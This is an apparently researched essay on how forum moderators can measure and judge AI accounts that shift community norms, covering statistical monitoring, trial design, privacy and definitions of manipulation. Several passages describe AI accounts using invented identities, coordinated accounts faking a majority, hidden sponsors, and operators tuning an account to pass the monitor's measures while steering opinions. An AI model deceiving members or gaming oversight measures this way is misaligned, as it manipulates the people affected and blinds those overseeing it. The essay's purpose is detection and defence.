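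If the alarm is set at 3 and months vary independently, a false alarm occurs about once every ten years on average. A sudden, lasting fall of one standard deviation triggers the alarm after about six months. A rule based on single extreme months, set to give equally rare false alarms, would take about a year to detect the same fall. These figures depend on an accurate baseline. An average from only 12 months could easily be off by 0.29 standard deviations, and an error of that size in the wrong direction would cause a false alarm every three years.

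Diffuse influence is harder to date. If toxicity slid steadily by two standard deviations over a year, the total would typically pass 3 only in about the ninth month. It would start rising around the fourth, so the change would seem to have begun later than it did. Vogt and Dette (2014), in *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes*, note that methods for gradual changes are less developed than those for sudden ones. Their method compares averages over the early parts of a period with the average over the whole period to find where they begin to differ. It doesn't assume that the change is linear, but a slower start still makes the date less certain.

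When programs search a finished series for change points, the results also depend on the programs' settings. *Against the Others! Detecting Moral Outrage in Social Media Networks* (2020), a study of Twitter, calls the choice of penalty decisive. The penalty is how much extra evidence the program requires before it adds another change point, so a higher penalty produces fewer change points. The moderators should use the baseline period to choose the penalty.

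The penalty is the amount of extra evidence the program requires before it adds another change point, so the program finds fewer changes when the penalty is higher. The moderators should choose the penalty using the baseline period.

A brief surge can also look like a new norm. *Measuring Online Emotional Reactions to Events* (2023) compares the two weeks before each change point with the peak afterwards and the level two weeks later. This separates short reactions, such as those to Valentine's Day, from longer ones. To identify a new norm, the second comparison would need to come much later, perhaps after six months.

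Similar methods work on individuals and networks. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) looks for change points in each user's weekly activity across subreddits, but it establishes only whether users changed, not how. *Detecting change points in the large-scale structure of evolving networks* (Peel and Clauset, 2014) presents a method that also estimates what kind of change occurred. This method would suit the forum's reply network.

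### False alarms from many measures

The 64% chance of at least one false alarm from 20 independent measures applies to a single round of tests. Repeating the round every month would produce an average of 12 false alarms a year on a forum where nothing had changed.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays true ones. By Halme and Koivunen's approximation, the shortest achievable delay is ln(γ)/I, where γ is the average time between false alarms and I is the information each month provides. For a shift of one standard deviation, I is 0.5. If 20 measures together are to produce no more false alarms than one measure would, each must produce them 20 times less often, which adds ln(20)/0.5, or about 6 months, to the delay. For a shift of half a standard deviation, I is 0.125 and the added delay is about 24 months. Using three main measures instead would reduce that to about 9 months,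 which is a strong reason to choose a few in advance.

Even strict monitoring can't guarantee that the first alarm is probably real. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if nothing ever changes, any alarm will be false, however late it comes. They propose limiting errors relative to the expected length of monitoring. If the moderators expect to monitor for 24 months and accept a false discovery rate (the expected share of reported changes that are false) of 10%, they would allow 10%/24, or about 0.4 percentage points, per month.

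The method doesn't require the measures to be independent, which is useful because a forum's measures rarely are. An election, for example, could change vocabulary, votes and replies in the same week. Five simultaneous alarms may therefore have one cause, so the moderators shouldn't count them as five pieces of evidence.

### Why randomising whole communities is costly

Randomly choosing which forums get an AI account would give better evidence of cause than monitoring one forum. But members of the same forum resemble one another, so each additional member adds less information than an unrelated person would. Researchers describe this resemblance with the intra-community correlation (ICC), which is 0 if members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction,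 called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of members per community. With 20 communities of 200 members and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 4,000 people therefore provide about as much information as 365 independent people (4,000/10.95).

Recruiting more people from the same forums barely helps. A sample of 8,000 people from 20 forums, with 400 members in each, provides about as much information as 382 independent participants. Spreading the same 8,000 people across 40 forums raises that figure to about 730. With 20 forums, a trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take roughly 690 forums. Measuring everyone before the trial would reduce both the smallest detectable difference and the number of forums needed.

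The ICC for online norms could be higher than 0.05, since shared norms make members alike. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most ICCs in practice are between 0 and 0.20. At an ICC of 0.20, the 4,000 people would provide only as much information as 98 independently sampled people.

### Introducing the AI in stages

A stepped-wedge trial makes better use of a limited number of communities. Brown and Lilford (2006) explain in *The stepped wedge trial design* that every group eventually receives the intervention, but in random order. In a 12-month trial of twenty forums, for example, sets of four could get the AI in months 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Each forum would then provide data both with and without the AI.

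Changes over time can distort the result, because more forums have the AI towards the end. In this schedule, the average month with the AI comes 4.7 months later than the average month without it. If toxicity were falling everywhere by 0.001 a month for other reasons, a simple comparison would show a drop of 0.0047 that the AI did not cause. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes comparisons between groups in the same period, which preserve the benefit of randomisation, from comparisons of each group before and after its switch.

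The design is less suited to detecting slow influence. By month 11 every forum has the AI, so researchers can compare at most eight months of exposure with none. Detecting a norm change that takes two years would require a much longer trial, in which the last forums wait at least two years to get the AI.

### When AI is everywhere, hidden or tuned to the test

If AI use spreads to every forum at about the same time, researchers have no unexposed forum for comparison. They can compare people who probably use AI a lot with those who don't, but this misses any effect that both groups share. If heavy users became 0.05 points politer and everyone else 0.03 points politer, the comparison would show a difference of only 0.02 points. Wang and colleagues found that active commenters on r/politics became less toxic although they showed fewer signs of using ChatGPT, and suggested that conversational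 norms had shifted. Comparing them with less active commenters can't test that explanation, because both groups read the same threads.

A more promising approach, borrowed from the podcast study, is to use the audit to predict which habits will spread and which will stay the same, and then compare the two groups. This would reveal AI's influence on particular habits, but not a change that affected all of them equally.

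Undisclosed AI accounts can distort both the baseline and the comparison forums. If they moved members of the comparison forums half as far as the disclosed account moved the repair forum's members, difference-in-differences would show only half the effect. Choosing panel members who were posting before ChatGPT's release makes the panel less likely to include undisclosed AI accounts, although someone can buy an old account. Undisclosed accounts can also still influence the real people on the panel.

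An operator who knows the measures could also tune an AI account to pass them, for example by matching the forum's vocabulary while steering its opinions. No study appears to have tested this on a real forum. The closest evidence is from Chen and colleagues, who told agents to adopt more of their partners' phrasing. Consensus did not change significantly, but the agents' influence on concepts relative to words fell by 43%. A simple instruction can therefore change the kind of influence an agent has without significantly changing a main measure such as consensus.

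Measures of what members do are harder to game than measures of the AI's own text. The moderators could also keep some survey questions and tracer habits secret until the monitoring ends. Neither precaution would stop an account that changed members' views slowly enough to stay within normal variation.

### Access to data, privacy and consent

If the repair forum is a subreddit, outside researchers may lose access to its data before the study ends. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit planned to stop accepting new requests for its public data interface on 31 October 2026 and to close public access in March 2027. Bots and research tools must move to Reddit's own developer platform or operate under a commercial agreement. *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that people who read without an account will soon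 lose access too, which could change who sees and votes on comments partway through the study.

Researchers can also get platform data in other ways. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* describes a programme that gives dozens of researchers privacy-preserving access to Reddit data, including for work on detecting AI-generated content. Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025) reports that European Union rules in effect since 29 October 2025 let qualified researchers request internal data from very large platforms. The European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025) says that applicants must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or ways to reduce them, and publish their results free of charge.

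These rules would not cover a small independent forum, but its owners could share their own records. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research on large platforms. It is safest for moderators to arrange access before the AI arrives and, if the platform's terms allow, to store the baseline where the platform's later decisions can't affect it.

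Collecting this data creates risks for members. A record of how someone's language, votes and friendships changed over two years could reveal far more than any single post, and people can often use a search engine to find who wrote a quoted comment. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page by Croatia's communications regulator, HAKOM, mentions secure processing environments, where researchers can analyse data without taking copies away. A forum could use the same arrangement, replace usernames with codes, and publish only totals.

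The moderators should announce the monitoring to everyone and follow individuals only with their permission. Members should be able to withdraw from this panel at any time, and when an author deletes a post, the monitor should delete its copy. However, asking permission affects the results. If members were evenly split over the AI account, but 60% of its supporters and 30% of its critics joined the panel, two thirds of the panel would be supporters. Comparing the panel's average behaviour with anonymous totals for the whole forum would help reveal such a bias. Secretly tracking everyone would avoid the bias, but it would mean studying members without asking them, as the r/ChangeMyView researchers did.

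## Telling welcome influence from manipulation

Even a perfect monitor would measure only how much the repair forum had changed, not whether the change was good. Moderators therefore have to ask separately whether members want the change and whether the AI brought it about in an acceptable way. The answers can differ, since an account could argue honestly for banning jokes, win the argument and leave members with a forum they enjoy less. Manipulation also sometimes benefits its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. It seems plausible that the friend was right to do so, but also that honest help would have been better.

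### What counts as manipulation

A lot of innocent influence has little to do with reasoning. People who dress up for a job interview give the interviewer almost no evidence of what they are like on other days, and it would be odd to call them manipulators. Yet some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or disrupts reasoning. Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

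Others define manipulation as trickery. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". Robert Noggle includes emotions and attention as well as beliefs, so making someone feel guiltier than the situation deserves would count. The trickery definition fits Iago's treatment of Othello but not nagging, which needn't involve any falsehood.

Nagging is easier to explain as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. Most philosophers who discuss pressure say only that some manipulation works this way.

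A fourth definition, influential in debates about technology, is that "manipulation is hidden influence" (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*). Influence is hidden when people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The full definition also requires that the manipulator acts intentionally and exploits a weakness in how the person makes decisions.

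Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. For example, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but feels guilty anyway and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that if manipulation required secrecy, a trick would stop being manipulation if the target happened to spot it, even though the manipulator had done exactly the same thing. On Klenk's account, manipulators are careless, in that they want someone to do, think or feel something but disregard whether their method reveals any reasons for it.

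Secrecy alone is a particularly poor test for diffuse influence. In the picture game with mugs and cups, hardly anyone noticed the chatbot's choice of words, but few people would say that it had manipulated the players into saying "mug". Newcomers to any forum absorb its habits in much the same way, without noticing. The difference between manipulation and welcome influence has to lie in the operator's intentions or carelessness, which cannot be determined by measuring members' behaviour.

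Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. Moderators can do this without agreeing on a definition.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

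- The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Their objective or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group.
- They do this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- The people affected take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to somebody.

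The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the European Commission's guidelines as requiring only that the system use manipulative techniques, even though "purposefully" might suggest that a human has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines also allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but has to explain the system's objectives and how it works.

Diffuse influence doesn't fit these conditions well. A member who becomes gentler over a year may never make an identifiable decision, and a bland forum would hardly count as a significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the factors in judging harm, so slow influence isn't excluded in principle. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* says that the bans should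 be read narrowly, because breaking them can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Members could still have good reason to object to influence that is legal.

### Labels and biographies

A label identifying an account as automated is the easiest signal to check. Moderators can see whether an account has one. They can also test whether members notice the labels by asking a sample of them which accounts are automated, since an unnoticed label discloses very little. The best argument for labels comes from Susser and colleagues, who say that people can take an influence into account in their decisions if they know about it.

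Knowing about an influence isn't always enough to resist it, though. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why, does her best to ignore them, and still begins to doubt her decision. A label can also identify an account as a bot without disclosing its purpose. The repair forum's bot could say it was a bot in every reply and never mention that its operator had told it to talk people out of doing their own repairs.

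Moderators can also check whether an account's claims about itself are true. If the operator cooperates, they can compare a sample of first-person claims with the operator's records. Otherwise they can look for contradictions, such as an account that claims to be an electrician in March and a retired teacher in May. This matters because a personal story such as "I rewired my own house and it took a weekend" gives a beginner useful evidence only if it really happened.

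Many false claims are harmless, however. A member might misstate their job or home town to protect their privacy. Manipulation can also involve true claims, as with the doctor and the reluctant patient, where the doctor's authority was real.

### Reasons and challenges

An account that gives reasons members can check leaves the decision to them. A moderator could take 100 of the account's comments and count how many of the factual claims come with a source that supports them. But this check can miss selective evidence. If the account mentions only repairs that ended in a fire or a flood, members could confirm that every story is true and still come away with a badly exaggerated idea of the danger.

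Norms depend on claims about what other people think, which are especially hard to check. Klenk discusses an example in which Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised to treat African American defectors well. The propagandists knew that African American soldiers recognized the promise as false, but they aimed to make white soldiers doubt their comrades' loyalty. On a forum, "most of us are tired of the sarcasm" could work similarly, since members who don't believe it may still worry that others do.

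The philosopher Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Moderators could test whether an account responds to reasons by challenging 50 of its comments that contain a known mistake and 50 that are correct. An account that backs down on 45 of the mistakes and only 5 of the correct comments is responding to the evidence, but if it also backs down on 40 of the correct comments, it is just agreeing with whoever challenges it.

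Counting concessions without checking who was right would be misleading. The covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView conceded something in most of their comments, even though they were there to persuade. Some honest members never reply to criticism.

### Accounts acting together, and who benefits

One operator with many accounts can make one opinion look like several. If 5 of the 20 people in a thread prefer gentle replies, adding ten accounts with the same preference would raise their share from a quarter to half (15 of 30). Since members judge what is normal partly by how many people seem to do it, this could change a norm without anyone arguing for it. Moderators can look for accounts that post at the same times, share unusual phrases, or regularly turn up to support one another.

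Such patterns also have innocent causes. A team of moderators may post the same warning in every thread, and strangers who use the same chatbot will share its phrases without coordinating. Coordination also doesn't always create a false majority. The r/ChangeMyView accounts, for example, had one operator but rarely appeared in the same thread.

A hidden sponsor is harder to find. Moderators can ask the operator who pays and what instructions the AI has, then test the answer by comparing the account's recommendations with those the same model makes without its instructions. If a drill manufacturer is secretly funding the repair forum's account, the account may recommend that company's drills more often. The philosopher Radim Belohrad argues that a manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions", and a concealed commercial motive is an obvious example.

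But the manufacturer might pay for accurate answers that never favour its products, simply because it hopes more people will take up home repairs. Members would be entitled to know about the money, but the answers might not mislead anyone. And manipulation needn't benefit the manipulator. The father in Klenk's example believed New York was dangerous and wanted to keep his daughter safe.

### Objecting, leaving and undoing the change

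If members can criticise the AI, block it or leave without losing much, it at least isn't coercing them. Moderators can count how many critical comments stay up and how many people block the AI, and check whether critics get fewer replies afterwards. These measures are most useful for detecting pressure.

The freedom to leave is a weaker safeguard for norms, because a member who blocks an AI account still reads replies by everyone who has adopted its manner. Nor does that freedom make an influence honest. Another of Klenk's examples is Marianne, a moderate Republican on Twitter who knows that the more radical people she follows are trying to provoke her. She could unfollow them at any time, but still comes away more resentful of the media and the left.

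One test of reversibility is to withdraw the account and see what remains. The best argument for reversibility is that a mistake about the AI harms members less if they can undo a change they come to regret. But lasting influence isn't necessarily bad. If the account has taught people to switch off the power before touching a socket, nobody would want that habit to fade. And covert persuasion is no less covert if it wears off within weeks, as it did in the pilot for the eight-week chatbot experiment. The criterion should be whether members could reverse the change if they wanted to, rather than whether it disappears by itself.

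### Approval after the fact

The remaining signal is whether members approve of the change once they know everything about it. Moderators would tell them what the account did, who ran it, what it was for and what the monitor found, then ask whether they wanted to keep the change. Susser and colleagues write that people who discover they have been manipulated "feel played". If members don't feel that way after learning all this, that counts strongly in the account's favour.

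It is also the only one of these signals that comes from directly asking the people concerned what they want. A moderator's view is no substitute, since moderators and other members can want quite different things. Members should answer separate questions about the change and the method, because someone might be glad that the forum is friendlier but furious about how it happened, and a deceptive method is still deceptive when members approve of the result.

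The difficulty is that the AI may have changed the standards by which members judge it. Suppose 40% of members wanted gentler replies before the account arrived, and a year later 70% approve of them. Members may have learned something, for example that beginners who get a kind answer come back and help others. Or they may have grown so used to gentleness that ordinary bluntness now seems rude. The survey result would be 70% in both cases. (Philosophers use the term adaptive preferences for preferences that have adjusted to people's circumstances.)

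As a partial remedy, moderators could ask members before the AI arrives which of several possible changes they would accept, and record the answers. The list should include changes the moderators hope won't happen. The AI's influence on the forum can't have shaped these answers. But people are often poor judges of things they haven't tried, and the old standards weren't necessarily better. For example, members of a forum that had always mocked beginners might have voted to keep doing so.

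Former members can also help, since they may still hold the standards they had when they left. Those who left after the AI arrived are a biased group, since some left because of it. People who left in the year before it arrived are more useful, because the AI didn't cause them to leave and they never saw its replies, although they may have encountered similar accounts elsewhere.

The best comparison comes from hiding the account's comments from a random group of members. Suppose 70% of members who see the comments approve of gentler replies, compared with 55% of those who don't. The 15-point gap estimates the effect of seeing the AI's comments directly. The rise from 40% to 55% could come from other members' gentler replies, which both groups read, or from a wider trend. If the comments are hidden from only 50 of 500 regulars, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 29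 points. With 250 in each group, it runs from about 7 to 23.

Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whether members had learned something or merely got used to it. Moderators could ask members beforehand what they would count as an improvement, such as more correct answers or more beginners returning. If those things improved, members would have a reason for their approval that predates the AI. If they got worse while approval rose, the standards would be more likely to have moved. It would also help to show both groups old and new threads without dates, so that members could judge the replies without knowing which were supposed to be better.

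If members who were asked beforehand, members who left and members who never saw the account all approve of the change, the moderators can be fairly confident that it is welcome, even though none of these groups is a neutral judge. If only the exposed members approve, the moderators have good reason to pause the account and let members discuss the results.

### What communities say they want

Many communities have already written rules about AI. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The share with a rule about AI rose from 0.6% to 1.2% overall, and from 8.4% to 17.1% among the largest 1% of subreddits.

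Of the 4,458 AI rules found in 2024, 55% were outright bans, 24% were bans with exceptions and 18% asked for disclosure. (A rule could be in more than one category.) Some were more imaginative. For example, one community allows salsa recipes written by AI as long as the poster makes the salsa and adds a real photo of it, which requires posters to make claims that others can check.

The rules are limited evidence about slow influence, because 57% concerned images or art and only 7% mentioned text. The most common stated reasons were low quality (13%), inauthenticity (12%) and low effort (11%). The objection that AI content was misleading appeared in only 1.7% of the rules. Lloyd and colleagues also warn that rules are an imperfect guide to values, because communities tend to write them after a dispute. Support forums were less likely to have AI rules, perhaps because their members already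 agreed.

Not all communities want disclosure. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes r/aianimeart, where every submission must be AI-generated, and r/aiArt, which forbids members from questioning whether an image was made with AI. In interviews for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), some Reddit moderators described AI use as a spectrum from benign to problematic, while a moderator of r/WritingPrompts said anyone who used it there would be banned.

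The history forum r/AskHistorians removes AI-generated answers because they can take attention from better ones, a reason that has little to do with manipulation. Gilbert (2026), a researcher who helps to moderate the forum, explains in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that a good answer takes an expert a long time to write, while Reddit's voting system rewards whatever appears first. Gilbert says the team removes short answers and jokes on the same grounds. A moderator who checked only for manipulation would miss an AI account that was labelled, honest and open to correction but still crowded people out.

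Gilbert also reports that members of r/AskHistorians increasingly accuse one another of being AI or using it, and that one of the accused was a famous historian. The accused are often people who are learning English or who have disabilities. The moderators remove public accusations, allow some uses of AI and hear appeals, but they have sometimes banned real people by mistake, and some wrongly flagged members have withdrawn. Enforcing disclosure too eagerly can therefore drive away the members a forum is trying to protect.

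### Three cases where the signals conflict

The table applies the signals to three AI participants: a labelled bot that makes discussion more civil, a covert account with an invented life story, and a writing tool with a slant its makers didn't intend.

| Signal | Civility bot | Covert account | Writing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Labelled, but its purpose may be unclear | None | Readers rarely know that anyone used it |
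| True identity | Yes | No | Yes, the author is a real person |
| Checkable reasons | May give none for being civil | Sources can be checked, the life story can't | Depends on the post |
| Response to challenge | Depends on the software | May be good | The author can answer |
| Coordination | None | Possible | None, but posts may look coordinated |
| Hidden sponsor | The operator can say | Unknown | Not necessarily |
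| Dissent and exit | Members can block it | Members don't know there is anything to object to | People who don't use it still read edited posts |
| Reversibility | Easy to test | Hard to test until someone finds the account | Easy to test |
| Approval once told | Possible, but standards may have changed | The result may please people who resent the method | Unknown until an audit finds the slant |

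The civility bot looks acceptable on most counts, but its influence could still be hidden, because members may know that it is a bot without knowing that they are copying its tone. On r/politics, even comments classed as human became slightly less hostile after ChatGPT's release, though the evidence that ChatGPT caused this is weak. If the operator wants civility because it makes discussions better, and says so, members can agree or disagree. But under Klenk's definition, even a labeled bot would be manipulative if the operator chose a polite tone to keep people on the site and never considered whether members had any reason to want it.

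A covert account can present a good argument under a false identity. The accounts on r/ChangeMyView often claimed identities they couldn't have had, but they also cited sources that a reader could look up. A poster who checked a source and found that it supported the argument might sensibly keep the new opinion and still be right to object to having been lied to. The subreddit's moderators said they would have refused permission for the experiment, and that objection doesn't depend on the arguments being bad.

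The writing tool is the hardest to classify. Some models shift people's posts towards one side of a political issue, apparently without anyone having planned it. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intention, so it excludes an accidental slant. Klenk's definition may not apply either if the makers only wanted to improve the writing and weren't trying to influence what readers think. However, in Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, Klenk warns of unwitting manipulation by generative AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that such manipulation might be traced to a designer who didn't take enough care.

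Before an audit, the tool's makers may not know about the slant. If the audit reveals it and they leave it in place without telling anyone, the slant becomes much harder to call an accident, even though the tool and its effect on readers are the same.

Adding the signals up into a score would give bad results. A covert account with an invented biography would pass seven of the nine tests if it worked alone, had no sponsor, gave checkable sources, corrected its mistakes, was easy to block, had effects that members could undo, and had made a change they liked. A labelled bot that gives no reasons and never answers a challenge might pass fewer, yet many communities would prefer the bot. Moderators could instead make honesty about identity and purpose a condition of entry, because they can ask for it before the AI has influenced anyone. They could then use the other signals to decide when an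 admitted account needs a closer look.
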